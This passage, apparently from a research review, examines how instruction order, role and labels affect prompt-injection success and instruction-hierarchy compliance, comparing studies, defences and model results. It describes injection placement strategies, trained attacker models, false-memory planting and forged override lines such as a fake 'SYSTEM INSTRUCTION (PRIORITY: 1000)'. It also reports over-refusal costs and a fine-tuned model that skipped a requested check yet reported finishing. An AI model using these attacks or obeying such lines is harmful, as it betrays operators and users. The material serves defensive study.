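Researchers trained GPT-3.5 on data based on the instruction hierarchy, then tested it with a system message that told it to refuse certain requests and an extra line that told it to ignore that restriction. A model that uses roles should disregard the extra line in a user message but give it weight in the system message. The trained model refused 99.8% of the time when the line was in the user message and 99.2% when it was in the system message. Before the training, those rates were 100% and 74%. The training seems to have taught the model to disregard a certain kind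 of wording and made it less sensitive to which role the wording came from.

Wang and colleagues then trained Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on harmless examples, to avoid teaching the models what attacks look like. The system message gave a task, such as classifying a question, and the user message contained text that the model could mistake for a request. The correct response always treated the user's text as material for the task. After training on about 2,300 of these examples, Llama resisted 90% of one set of attacks, up from 10%.

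This apparent success depended partly on position. When the researchers put general sentences, such as "You are an AI assistant", before the main instruction in the system message, the model became much more likely to obey the user's text. Putting the same sentences after the main instruction had a much smaller effect. In a simplified version of the test, the first insertions reduced accuracy from 100% to below 50%.

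The added sentences might have distracted the model by their content, so Wang and colleagues ran two further tests. In the first, they inserted only blank tokens. In the second, they changed only the position numbers the model receives, so that the main instruction appeared farther from the start. In both tests, as the distance grew, the model gradually stopped treating the instruction as binding. The second test is unusually strong evidence that position matters, because the words, their order and their role stayed the same.

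Wang and colleagues attribute this to training in which the main instruction always came at the start, so a model could tell the roles apart equally well by position or by which text was in the system message. They suspect that models detect position more easily than role markers because the markers are rare in the text used for earlier training. A model that learned to rely on position would do well on any benchmark with a short system message at the start.

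It isn't clear how common the shortcut is in newer models. By itself, it would make a model less likely to follow an operator's instruction when that instruction moves to the end of the input. The opposite happened in WhoWins, where Qwen 3 and gpt-oss followed the operator more often when the system or developer message came last. Either those models didn't learn the shortcut, or a stronger recency effect hid it.

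### The boundary between messages

No published study appears to have traced the message-boundary reversal to a mechanism. *Position, Role or Label?* measured only the models' replies, not their activations, but its results still make some explanations unlikely.

Splitting two lines into separate messages puts a few marker tokens between them, but it doesn't change their order and barely changes how far either is from the reply. Causal masking, positional encodings and residual connections work the same way in both layouts, so by themselves they can't explain why the first line loses so much of its advantage. The cause must involve the markers, whose meaning a model has to learn.

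Chat training is the most obvious place for a model to learn to favor later instructions. In the training conversations, the last user message normally contains the current task and sometimes corrects an earlier request. A model that learned this pattern would favor the later of two messages, but not necessarily the later of two lines within one message. *IHEval* gives a similar explanation for why models follow users' corrections.

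This would explain why the later message gains, but not why the first line wins inside a single message. Masking may contribute to the first line's advantage. But the two lines in WhoWins are short and adjacent, so a smooth influence profile like those Herasimchyk and colleagues measured would give them similar weight, except very close to either end of the input. An advantage of 95% to 5% probably needs a further cause, such as a learned tendency to treat the first statement of a rule as the main one.

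Comparing model families can't isolate the cause of the reversal, because they differ in both training and chat format. A cleaner test would give one model the same conflicting instructions before and after its chat training. If chat training causes the reversal, the earlier version should respond to the two layouts in almost the same way.

Researchers could also look for the cause inside a single model by replacing the markers between two messages with the same number of neutral tokens, then copying in the activations that the real markers produce. If copying the activations alone made the model switch from following the first line to following the second, the information behind the reversal would have to pass through the markers.

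## Where an injected instruction is placed and how often it succeeds

If a model favors whatever it reads last, anyone who can write a web page or file that it reads may be able to exploit that. The earliest prompt injections explicitly asked models to favor the later instruction. In 2022, people discovered that they could often redirect a language model by adding a line telling it to ignore its previous instructions. Such a line has the same form as a real correction, like a user's "use snake_case instead", but it works only if the model lets a stranger cancel what the operator or user asked for.

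Appeals of this kind are now among the weaker attacks. In *Where You Inject Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried one on GPT-5.4 in 30 test cases, and it never succeeded. Neither did two other stock attacks. Thirty failures are still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 10%. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) had five models fill in industrial paperwork, such as safety data sheets and customs forms. Injected requests to override the original instructions succeeded 47.7% of the time, the lowest rate of five categories. Requests to change a fact succeeded in 74% to 97% of trials, depending on the task, perhaps because they look like ordinary corrections.

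### What "position" can mean

Suppose the invoicing company's model works as an agent, which means that it carries out a task in many steps by calling tools. Somewhere in what it reads is an instruction from an outsider. Studies of where that instruction sits have measured four different things:

- **Place within a document.** The instruction can be in the first line of a file or the last.
- **Place among fields.** A tool that looks up a customer returns several fields, such as a name, an address and a note, and the instruction can be in an earlier or later one.
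- **Timing.** The agent can read the instruction at the second step of its task or the twelfth.
- **Source.** The instruction can be in an email, a web page, a code file or a chat message.

Moving an injected instruction often changes more than one of these factors, but the user's request usually still comes first. Most of these experiments therefore show how much the injected text's surroundings and its distance from the model's next action affect its success. They don't test an order effect in the way that swapping two casing instructions does.

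When an agent reads a text during a task is also easy to confuse with how recent that text is in its input. An agent chooses its next action after each tool result, so the text it has just read is the latest in its input, whether at step two or step twelve, and becomes older only for later steps.

### Start, middle or end of a document

Guo and colleagues built 30 long tasks in three simulated settings: coding, office workflows and general tool use. In each comparison, they kept the injected wording the same and put it at the start, middle or end of what the agent would read. They used code to check whether the attack had worked, and calculated success rates using only runs in which the agent had read the injected text.

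*LongPIBench* (2026) tested injections in long documents that a model had to review or summarize. In *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants*, Day, Yadlapalli and colleagues (2026) asked gpt-oss-120b to explain code repositories and varied the position of an instruction in the README file. The table gives their results for plain text, again only for runs in which the agent opened the file.

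| Study | Task | Start | Middle | End | Half-effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Coding, GPT-5.4 | 12.6% | 11.1% | 13.0% | −0.02 |
| Guo and colleagues | Workflows, GPT-5.4 | 2.3% | 3.3% | 5.7% | −0.47 |
| Guo and colleagues | Tool use, GPT-4o | 39.5% | 40.1% | 51.2% | −0.24 |
| *LongPIBench* | Code review | 53% | over 53% | 87% | −0.89 |
| Day and colleagues | README file, gpt-oss-120b | 8% | 4% | 2% | +0.72 |

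The last column is half the difference between the log-odds of success at the start and at the end, so a positive number means the instruction succeeded more often at the start. It resembles the earlier *p*, except that here the instruction moves within neutral text instead of swapping positions with a conflicting instruction.

Guo and colleagues say injections at the end of a source are consistently more effective than those at the start, and suggest this is because they are closer to the agent's next action. But in coding, the end beat the start by only 0.4 percentage points, and the largest percentage-point gain was on GPT-4o, an old model. The workflow result looks large on the logit scale but rests on few successes. Ten tasks, four sources and five attack goals give at most 200 attempts per position if each combination ran once, so the gap between 2.3% and 5.7% would be about seven successful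 attacks.

*LongPIBench* also tested paper reviews and email summaries. Injections in the middle or at the end again succeeded more often than those at the front, though the effect was especially large in code review. In the email test, the start and end positions were the first and last sentences, but the middle position was inside an attachment, so that comparison changed the injection's source as well as its position.

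Day and colleagues found the opposite trend. They argue that by the time the agent reaches a late line in a README, it has read enough to treat the whole file as a description of the project. Disguised formatting reversed this trend, so the effect of position depends on how the injected text is presented.

Something other than position also had a large effect in Day and colleagues' study. In their main experiment, which placed the instruction at the start of the README in 100 repositories, the model followed it in 31% to 48% of the sessions in which it opened the file. In the position test, which used ten of those repositories, the rate at the start was only 8%. This difference between the two experiments, which used the same model and the same place in the file, is much larger than the fall from 8% to 2%.

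Language models also rank search results, and the owner of a page can inject text meant to move the page up the list. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) compared injections at the front of a passage with injections at the back. Position made relatively little difference when a model compared two passages at a time. It mattered more when the model chose from a larger set, but which position worked better depended on the model family and the type of attack.

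Watson and colleagues found that injections succeeded 73.2% of the time at the end of the prompt and 57.0% of the time at a random place inside the source document. This 16-point gap could be a recency effect, but it could also come entirely from the change in who appeared to be speaking, because text at the end of the prompt arrives as part of the user's own request, which a model has good reason to follow. Guo and colleagues' coding tests show how much the apparent speaker can matter. For one attack goal, copying a sensitive file, GPT-5.4 complied every time when the instruction was at the end of the user's prompt, 17% of the time when it was in a README, and at most 5% of the time when it was in the other files tested.

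Injected instructions were more often found to work better at the end of a document than at the start, but neither position was better in all these studies. The evidence doesn't establish a general recency effect, particularly since the largest effects in the two directions are about the same size on the logit scale.

### Later fields and earlier steps

Mou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ToolHazard*, tested agents on 87 tasks in 28 simulated environments, with an average of about 16 steps per task. They put the injected text in the last writable field of a tool result, the second to last, or a random one, and found that injections succeeded more often in later fields. They also varied when the agent would meet the text, using the earliest possible point in the task, the second earliest, or a random one. Injections succeeded more often at earlier points.

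Both comparisons have a confound. The last field of a record may hold a different kind of information from the first, such as a free-text note instead of a title, and an instruction may seem less out of place in a note. Moving the injected text to a later step usually also changes its source. An agent that takes an unexpected route may also never reach the later text, and Mou and colleagues' success rate doesn't exclude such runs.

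Guo and colleagues separated the effect of when an agent reads a source from the effect of which source it is. They wrote a version of one four-source workflow task for each of the 24 possible reading orders, so that every source came first, second, third and last equally often. In 1,440 runs with GPT-5.4, the attack succeeded 6.8% of the time when the agent read the affected source first, 3.5% when that source came second, 5.4% when it came third and 4.9% when it came last. The 95% intervals overlap, and the success rate does not rise or fall steadily with position.

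This is better evidence about timing than Mou and colleagues' comparison, but it doesn't show that timing is irrelevant. The interval is 4.4% to 10.4% for the first place and 1.9% to 6.2% for the second. With success this rare, an early instruction could work twice as often as a later one and the test might not detect the difference. The differences between sources in the same runs, from 1.4% to 6.9%, were only somewhat clearer.

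An injected instruction that appears early could succeed more often even without a primacy effect, because the agent has more steps left in which to follow it. As a hypothetical example, if the agent has a 2% chance of following the instruction at every step after reading it, the chance that it does so at least once is 1 − 0.98¹⁴, or about 25%, when 14 steps remain, and about 8% when four remain.

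Exposure can't be the whole explanation, though. In a further coding experiment by Guo and colleagues, attacks succeeded 23.8% of the time in tasks with a single part and 10.7% in tasks with four or five parts, even though longer tasks normally give an agent more steps in which to obey the injected text. The other work may have drawn the agent's attention away from that text, or the longer tasks may have differed in some other way.

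### The source of the text

In coding tasks, GPT-5.4 followed injected instructions in README or to-do files 2.6 times as often, on average, as those in code or data files. Guo and colleagues call this the "trust region effect", meaning that agents act as if they trust some parts of their environment more than others. They inferred this from behavior and didn't measure trust inside the model.

Some of this pattern resembles correct behavior, because under OpenAI's Model Spec a README can have some delegated authority that a data file lacks. The model goes wrong when it extends that authority from naming conventions to harmful actions. Compliance also depended heavily on the requested action. GPT-5.4 obeyed a README instruction to list all the project's files 86% of the time, but never obeyed one to delete a sensitive file.

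The most effective sources for injections also varied between models. GPT-4o was most vulnerable to instructions injected in web pages, local files and reviews, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was more vulnerable to those in shared documents and calendar entries.

An instruction can't succeed if the agent never reads it, so some apparent effects of position are really effects of what the agent opens. Day and colleagues separate the two with a simple product:

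success rate = share of sessions in which the agent opens the file × share of those in which it complies

When the file was two folders deep, their agent opened it in 86% of sessions, and the attack succeeded in 38% of all sessions. When the file was four folders deep, the attack succeeded in 8.5% of sessions, partly because the agent opened the file less often. In Guo and colleagues' coding tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the README and to-do files in fewer than 5% of its runs, so its high compliance rate for those files is based on very few cases.

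Attacks can also fail for different reasons. In failed attacks where GPT-5.4 had read the injected instruction, it ignored the text in 67% of cases and explicitly rejected it in 33%. GPT-4o ignored the text in 81% of such cases, rejected it in less than 1%, and tried to comply but failed in the rest. Guo and colleagues interpret the ignored cases as ones where no safety mechanism intervened. But a model that treats a web page's instruction as information and continues with its task is following the Model Spec, and from outside this looks the same as overlooking the text.

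If models often gave injected text little attention, a more prominent position would help an attacker. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this. It studied documents designed to plant a false memory about the user, which the assistant might then act on in later conversations. In every vulnerable model it examined, successful injections received more attention than failed ones. But attention wasn't sufficient, since in a small test gpt-oss-20b gave the injected text a noticeable share of its attention and never complied.

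### Position beside wording and model

The next table compares how far different changes moved the success rate. The rows come from different tests, so the comparison is only rough.

| What changed | Test | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the document | Guo and colleagues, GPT-5.4 on coding | 11% to 13% |
| Position in the document | Guo and colleagues, GPT-4o on tool use | 40% to 51% |
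| Source | Guo and colleagues, GPT-4o on new tool-use tasks | 39% to 77% |
| Wording | Mou and colleagues, GPT-5 | 1% to 59% |
| Model | Guo and colleagues, seven models on coding | 0% to 67% |

The ranges for models and wording may be wider partly because seven models or six styles are more likely to include an extreme result than three positions are, but the gap is too large for that to be the main reason. Mou and colleagues also found that substantially more attacks succeeded when a tool's output was free text than when it was in a structured format.

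In one experiment on GPT-4o, Guo and colleagues changed the source of the injected instruction and then its wording, always placing it at the end of the source. Moving a fixed attack from a random source to the type where attacks had succeeded most often in earlier tests raised its success rate from 25.6% to 34.7% for new attack goals, and from 38.8% to 77.1% for new tasks. Replacing the fixed wording with wording that another model had learned by trial and error raised these rates further, to 62.7% and 81.8%. Each test set had 30 cases or fewer, so the exact gains are uncertain, but wording mattered more for new goals and source mattered more for new tasks.

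Placement did not help weak attacks on a stronger model. Guo and colleagues put three stock attacks in the locations their trained attacker had chosen, and all three still failed every time on GPT-5.4. The trained attacker's wording succeeded in 33.3% of cases. All the attacks reached the model, so the difference came from the wording.

Attackers may also struggle to predict which placement will work. Guo and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to choose where to place a fixed attack in tool-use tasks. Its first choice succeeded 42% of the time, while a fixed ranking based on average results from earlier tests succeeded 53% of the time. GPT-5.4 did better than the ranking in some of the workflow tests, and the two were about equal in coding. An attacker who can try many places will succeed more often than one who gets a single try, but part of that gain would come from the extra attempts even if position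 made no difference.

The choice of model had the largest effect. The table shows average success rates for Guo and colleagues' fixed attack in each setting.

| Model | Tool use | Coding | Workflows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.3% | 12.2% | 3.8% |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.2% | 14.4% | 6.6% |
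| GPT-5-mini | 0.0% | 19.0% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19.3% | 67.0% | 65.3% |
| GPT-4o | 43.6% | not tested | not tested |

The attack nearly always fails against the first three models, so the position of the injected text can make little difference. In all these tests the injected text came after the user's request, so a model that obeyed the latest instruction would have followed the injection far more often than these three did. Watson and colleagues saw a similar spread, from 10.7% for a Claude Sonnet model to 89.7% for Qwen2.5-7B.

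Position also can't matter much when an attack almost always works. With no defenses in place, one attack by Pulipaka and colleagues planted false memories about a user's views and circumstances in 99.8% of trials on GPT-5.5 and 95% on Kimi-K2.6 when the models managed their own memory.

### Rates the developers report

Tests that use a fixed attack underestimate the danger because real attackers adapt, so developers often test with automated attackers that adapt too. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI updated its system card for GPT-5.6 on August 3, 2026 with results from a model it had trained to carry out attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which a user tries to override a higher-ranked instruction. Indirect attacks, in which the instruction is in material that a tool supplies, succeeded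 on average 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against GPT-5.6 Terra and 2.94% against GPT-5.6 Luna. These are shares of attempts in OpenAI's test environments and don't measure the chance that a real product will be breached.

The success rate of injections against one model can also vary greatly with the setting. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's February 2026 results for the older Claude Opus 4.6, none of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface and reasoned at length, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6% without those safeguards and 57.1% with them.

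If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 86% after ten attempts, and success would be almost certain after 200. The actual figure of 78.6% suggests that nearly every attempt failed in some test scenarios, while in others an attempt succeeded quickly. An operator therefore can't use an average success rate to predict how well a particular product will resist a persistent attacker.

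The figures for GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 may not apply to the newer models that OpenAI and Anthropic have released, GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026) and Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026). OpenAI warns in its card that observing no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish reliability across settings, and the same caution applies to an injection success rate of 0%.

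## What operators can do with order, and what else helps

The invoicing company can fix its own contradiction by deleting one of the two casing lines. It can't delete a customer's request or an instruction hidden in a web page, so for those conflicts it has to make the model more likely to follow its rule. It can move the rule, repeat it, add a warning or a priority number, or choose a model with better training.

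### Sending the rule last

If a model favors later messages, an operator could send its rule after any message that might conflict with it. *Position, Role or Label?* tested this with the operator's rule in the system message (the developer message for gpt-oss) and with the same labeled text in a user message. The table shows how often the model followed the operator's rule, as a share of decided replies.

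| Model | Reasoning | System message, first | System message, last | Labeled user message, first | Labeled user message, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | off | 10% | 36% | 47% | 47% |
| Qwen3-8B | off | 10% | 33% | 37% | 51% |
| Qwen3-8B | on | 15% | 63% | 28% | 66% |
| Qwen3-14B | off | 9% | 51% | 25% | 68% |
| Qwen3-14B | on | 22% | 64% | 27% | 63% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | on | 42% | rejected | 47% | 60% |
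| gpt-oss-120b | on | 75% | 88% | 68% | 54% |

Moving the system message to the end helped the operator in both Qwen 3 and gpt-oss. But in Qwen 3, the operator then won a clear majority of conflicts only in the 4B, 8B and 14B models with reasoning on, and even there it lost about a third.

Qwen 3.5 rejects a late system message, so an operator using it would have to send the late rule as labeled text in a user message. With reasoning on, this worked fairly well in the five models with at least 4 billion parameters, which followed the labeled line 33% to 47% of the time when it came first and 57% to 64% when it came last. With reasoning off, the three largest models followed the late version less often than the early one. Moving labeled text to the end didn't help the gpt-oss models either, so they gained from late placement only when the rule was in a real developer message.

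Labeling text also creates a security risk, because a model that gives weight to the label will give the same weight to one that a customer forges.

In all these layouts the task came after both conflicting lines, so this experiment didn't test whether an operator's rule does better after the task. It might, as later user, tool and memory lines did in Qwen models.

### Repeating the task after outside text

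When a model works as an agent, a rule sent last doesn't stay last, because every tool call adds new text after it. Sandwiching deals with this by repeating the trusted instruction after each piece of untrusted text. The version in *RAISED* (2026) adds a user message after every tool response that begins with "Please always remember that your task is" and then repeats the user's original request. *MetaPI* (2026) describes a variant that puts the instruction before and after each tool output. Neither version inspects the tool output or removes anything from it.

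Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) found in *IH-Challenge* that sandwiching made GPT-5-Mini, an older OpenAI model, better at following higher-ranked instructions, with a slight drop in a combined measure of capability and response quality. They then trained the same model to respect rank and tried sandwiching and four other safeguards again. The safeguards added little protection to the trained model and reduced capability more than before, and some also weakened protection. An operator who added reminders to an older model should therefore check whether they still help after an upgrade.

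Sandwiching repeats an instruction and also makes it recent, so when it works, we can't tell whether the repetition or the recency helped. Researchers could separate the two by putting both copies before the untrusted text in one condition and one copy on each side of it in another. If the benefit comes from recency, only the second arrangement should help much.

To the extent that sandwiching relies on recency, any text that comes after the reminder gets the same advantage. Suppose an agent reads one web page, then a reminder, then a second page with an injected instruction. If the model favors the latest text, the second page now has the advantage over the reminder. Repeating the reminder after every tool response removes this advantage for text that arrives through a tool, but a document that the user pastes in after the last reminder still benefits from its position.

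A reminder can also restore an instruction that the user has changed. The version in *RAISED* repeats the original task throughout a conversation. If a user first asks for camelCase and then for snake_case, the next reminder repeats the camelCase request in a user message after the correction. A model that correctly follows the latest instruction would then switch back to camelCase. Operators who use sandwiching in long conversations can avoid this by updating the reminder whenever the request changes.

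### Warnings and self-checks

Operators can remind a model of the instruction hierarchy without repeating any particular rule. In the long conversations described earlier, Kariyappa and Suh added a system message after the user's conflicting request. The message told the model to follow the higher-ranked instruction, ignore the conflicting one and still answer. This warning sharply reduced violations of formatting rules, but made Claude Sonnet 4.6 do worse in some safety conflicts.

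They also tested two ways for a model to check itself:

- **Input check.** While the model starts its reply, a second run of the same model looks for a conflict between the latest message and earlier, higher-ranked instructions. If it finds one, the software discards the unfinished reply, adds a warning about that conflict and starts again.
- **Output check.** The model finishes a draft, then reviews it for violations. If it finds any, it rewrites the draft.

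The output check reduced violations of formatting rules by 81% to 99% across Gemma 4 31B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.3. It can catch a model that reasons correctly but then writes the wrong thing, which the input check can't. But in a test of Gemma on requests without conflicts, the output check increased the median response time by 48%, compared with 17% for the input check.

All three remedies worked less well against an attacker model that learned from its failures and had up to eight tries to rewrite each attack. The fixed warning helped Gemma, made little difference to GPT-5.3 and made Claude Sonnet 4.6 more vulnerable. The input check cut successful attacks by 56% on Gemma and 45% on GPT-5.3, and the output check cut them by 49% and 30%. The input check had detected nearly all the attacks that still succeeded, so most of these failures happened because the model followed the attack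 despite a specific warning.

False alarms varied greatly between models. For formatting rules, the table shows how often the input check detected a conflict and how often it warned of one when there was none.

| Model | Conflicts detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.6% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.3 | 99.4% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.2% | 12.2% |

These rates matter more when conflicts are rare. If 100 of 10,000 requests contain a conflict, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would correctly flag about 98 of them and wrongly flag about 1,200 of the others, so more than nine in ten warnings would be false. Its output check had a false alarm rate of 20.8% on safety requests, although a false alarm about the request doesn't necessarily lead the model to rewrite its draft.

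Stronger wording in a system message has a similar cost. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested 13 models with system prompts that set different priorities, such as answering directly or refusing unsafe requests. They used two measures from signal detection theory:

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] / 2

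Here *H* is the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses, *F* is the share of safe requests that it refuses, and *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. A higher *d′* means that the model is better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones. A lower *c* means that it refuses more readily. (This *c* has nothing to do with the earlier one for content.)

For example, a model that refuses 90% of unsafe requests and 10% of safe ones has a *d′* of 2.56 and a *c* of 0. If a stricter prompt raises these rates to 95% and 18%, *d′* stays the same and *c* falls to −0.36. The model catches more unsafe requests only because it refuses more of everything. Gupta and Tanwisuth found that changing the prompt mostly had this effect. More specific prompts also made models more willing to refuse without reliably making them better at distinguishing unsafe requests from safe ones.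 The finding is less certain for the three newest models, which they tested on 30 or fewer requests each.

Neither of these studies varied the order of the conflicting instructions. In Kariyappa and Suh's tests, the system message always came first and the fixed warning came last, so the warning's benefit could come from its content, position or role. Position alone can't explain the benefit of warnings in general, because in IH-Benchmark a system message at the start did much better when it also told the model to ignore attempts to override it.

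### Numbered priorities

An operator can also state the ranking explicitly by numbering instructions. In the WhoWins experiment with priority numbers, described earlier, models were told that the lower number wins. The numbers ranged from 1 to 6 and appeared in tags such as "[priority: 2]", and both conflicting user messages had the same label.

The table shows how often some of the models followed the lower number. The last column counts every usable reply, including those that followed neither instruction.

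| Model | Decided replies, reasoning off | Decided replies, reasoning on | All usable replies, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 51% | 53% | 25% |
| Qwen3-14B | 70% | 77% | 52% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 73% | 91% | 74% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 94% | 99% | 87% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 68% | 94% | 71% |
| gpt-oss-20b | always reasons | 92% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-120b | always reasons | 94% | 72% |

Reasoning clearly helped 9 of the 12 Qwen models, by up to 26 points; the exceptions were the three smallest, Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3.5-0.8B. Once the researchers accounted for which number should win, a wider gap between the two numbers made little difference, so numbering a rule 1 and everything else 6 is unlikely to help much.

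Laddha and colleagues also set a stricter standard that required models to follow the instruction with the lower number in at least 95% of usable replies. No model met it for any pair of priority levels. Qwen3.5-27B with reasoning on came closest overall, and most of its shortfall came from replies that followed neither instruction. Such replies still fail to give the operator the output it asked for.

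Because this experiment balanced the order, a preference for early or late text can't explain the high scores. The averages could still hide an order effect. For example, a model that follows the rule 75% of the time overall might do so 95% of the time when the higher-priority instruction comes last and 55% when it comes first.

Priority numbers are also easy to forge, because they are just another kind of label. One attack in the *IH-Challenge* paper is a user message with lines that start with "SYSTEM INSTRUCTION (PRIORITY: 1000)" and claim to override the real system message. Operators who use priority tags should remove anything that looks like one from text written by outsiders. A secret code in each genuine tag might also help. *MetaPI* describes a similar defense, which surrounds each tool output with a random marker created for that run, so that an attacker who wrote the text beforehand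 couldn't have known it. But that marker identifies untrusted text, not an instruction's priority, and the WhoWins experiment didn't test secret codes in priority tags.

### Training models to respect rank

Training can change the tendencies in a model that operators can only work around. Wallace and colleagues proposed the instruction hierarchy in 2024 and trained models on artificial conflicts between sources. Their original ranking had three levels: system, user and tool. OpenAI later added the developer level.

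Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues define the ranking as a procedure. Start with every possible reply, then go through the roles from highest to lowest. If *B* is the set of replies still allowed and *C* is the set that satisfies the next role's instructions, then

new *B* = *B* ∩ *C* if at least one reply is in both sets; otherwise *B* stays the same.

If the developer requires camelCase and the user asks for snake_case, no reply is in both sets, so the user's request has no effect. The formula doesn't include position, which is right for conflicts between ranks. But it fails when a user asks for camelCase and later for snake_case. No reply satisfies both requests, so *C* is empty and neither request has any effect. The model has to apply supersession first, then compare ranks. The same paper's instructions for an output checker do include supersession.

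The training itself works like this:

1. The researchers prepare a simple task with a higher-ranked instruction, such as "Output must be valid JSON", and an empty slot for a lower-ranked message. A short program can check whether a reply follows the higher-ranked instruction.
2. An attacker model writes a message for the slot, tries it on the model in training, sees whether it worked and revises it.
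3. The model in training answers the final version several times. The program scores the replies, and reinforcement learning makes the successful kind more likely.
4. Some tasks contain harmless requests that only look forbidden, such as asking for a made-up PIN when the system message protects a real one. Refusing these counts as a failure.

OpenAI calls the resulting internal model GPT-5 Mini-R. The table compares it with GPT-5-Mini, and higher scores are better in every row.

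| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 tests of robustness | 84% | 94% |
| System message against user | 84% | 95% |
| Developer message against user | 83% | 95% |
| System message against developer message | 86% | 86% |
| OpenAI's internal prompt injection test | 44% | 100% |
| Harmless requests that look forbidden | 79% | 100% |
| Preferred over OpenAI's older o1 model in chat | 71% | 66% |

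Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues also paid 127 people to attack the models, with bonuses for success. The attackers, who could revise their attempts as often as they liked, succeeded in 36% of tasks against the original model, 12% against the trained one, and 7% when the trained model also checked its own output. A model that scores perfectly on a fixed set of injections can therefore still fail against people who keep trying.

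Leaving out the harmless requests in step 4 raised average robustness slightly, from 94% to 96%, but lowered scores on tests of unnecessary refusal from 95% to 83% and helpfulness on safety-sensitive requests from 77% to 61%. *RAISED* gives examples of the same problem with tool output. In one, an inventory service returned a legitimate instruction to retry with an updated version. After supervised fine-tuning, the model instructed the user to retry instead of doing so itself. In a payroll task, the fine-tuned model skipped a check requested in the tool output and then reported that it had finished.

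All four sample tasks in the *IH-Challenge* paper put the higher-ranked message first. A model could solve them by learning to favor the earlier of two conflicting messages, the same shortcut that Wang and colleagues found in their training experiments. The paper's tests don't rule this out, because they focus on conflicts between ranks and not on a user's corrections. Better training data would sometimes put the higher-ranked message last. It would also include corrections by the same user, for which the later message should win, so that a model that always favored one position would lose points.

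Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*, trained models to reason about which instructions take priority before answering. They took about 7,200 tasks in which the system message sets a format or similar constraint, and had Claude rewrite half of the user messages to conflict with that constraint. They also added a hint to the system message telling the model to consider how the two messages relate and to give the system message precedence. The table shows scores on the conflicts in *IHEval*.

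| Model | Reasoning alone | With the hint | With the hint and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 32.1% | 34.3% | 57.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.8% | 46.5% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 40.7% | 47.8% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 71.1% | 91.0% | 92.5% |

For Qwen3.6-35B, the newest model here, nearly all of the benefit came from the hint, which operators can add without training anything. Unlike Kariyappa and Suh's warning, which comes at the end of the input, the hint is in the system message, so its effect doesn't depend on being the latest text. But Zheng and colleagues trained only on conflicts between a system message and a user, with the system message in its usual place at the start, so their results don't show whether the models would do as well if the system message came last.

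### Marking every token with its source

Changing the architecture could make a message's role harder for the model to overlook. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. In the usual design, the word "camelCase" has the same embedding whether an operator or a stranger wrote it. The model has to infer the source from the markers around the message and carry that information to the words inside.

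In 2024, Tong Wu and colleagues proposed instructional segment embeddings, which give each role its own list of numbers. The model learns these lists in training and adds the right one to every token:

input for a token = embedding of the word + embedding of its role

Each word of an operator's rule is then marked with its source, whether the rule is at the start of the input or thousands of tokens later. This should help with the shortcut that Wang and colleagues found.

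Adding role embeddings doesn't guarantee that the model will use them. If the system message always comes first in training, position and role embedding give the same information and the model can rely on either, so training would still need to vary the order. Role embeddings also can't correct a misleading role. If a user pastes an article into their own message, a line injected at the end of the article gets the user's embedding, like the rest of the message.

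Adding role embeddings requires retraining the model, so most operators would have to wait for a developer to do it. It is also unclear how well role embeddings or training on conflicts work when order changes. Laddha and colleagues reviewed earlier work on the instruction hierarchy and found no study that varied position, role and label together while keeping the text fixed.

### When operators use position against users

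Operators can use their control over where information goes to enforce legitimate rules, as discussed so far, but they can also use it against the people they serve. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Kirsten and colleagues (2025) describe system prompts as a mechanism of bias and study this by moving the same information between the system prompt and the user prompt. This normally changes both the role and the order.

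An operator could exploit order without giving the model any instruction. Suppose a shopping assistant compares two equally good products, and its model favors the first with a *p* of 0.90. If the operator always lists its own brand first, the model will recommend that brand 71% of the time. An inspector would find no biased sentence in the system prompt, and a customer who gets one recommendation would have nothing to compare it with.

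Operators could also use late placement and sandwiching to steer customers. For example, an operator could add "recommend the premium plan" after every customer message, where some models are more likely to follow it. A customer who repeatedly asks for the cheapest plan might never see why the assistant keeps recommending the premium one.

An auditor can detect the first practice by swapping the products' positions, running the same requests again, and checking whether the recommendations change. An honest operator can vary the order from one customer to the next, as Ohio does with candidates' names, so that the bias doesn't always favor the same seller. To detect the second practice, an auditor needs to see the model's full input, or at least be able to run the same conversation without the added text.

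### A test protocol

Results vary so much between models and layouts that an operator should test its own product. The WhoWins benchmark is available as a Python package that can run a model and score its replies, but an operator will learn more from conflicts that could occur in its own work. A reasonable test would go as follows:

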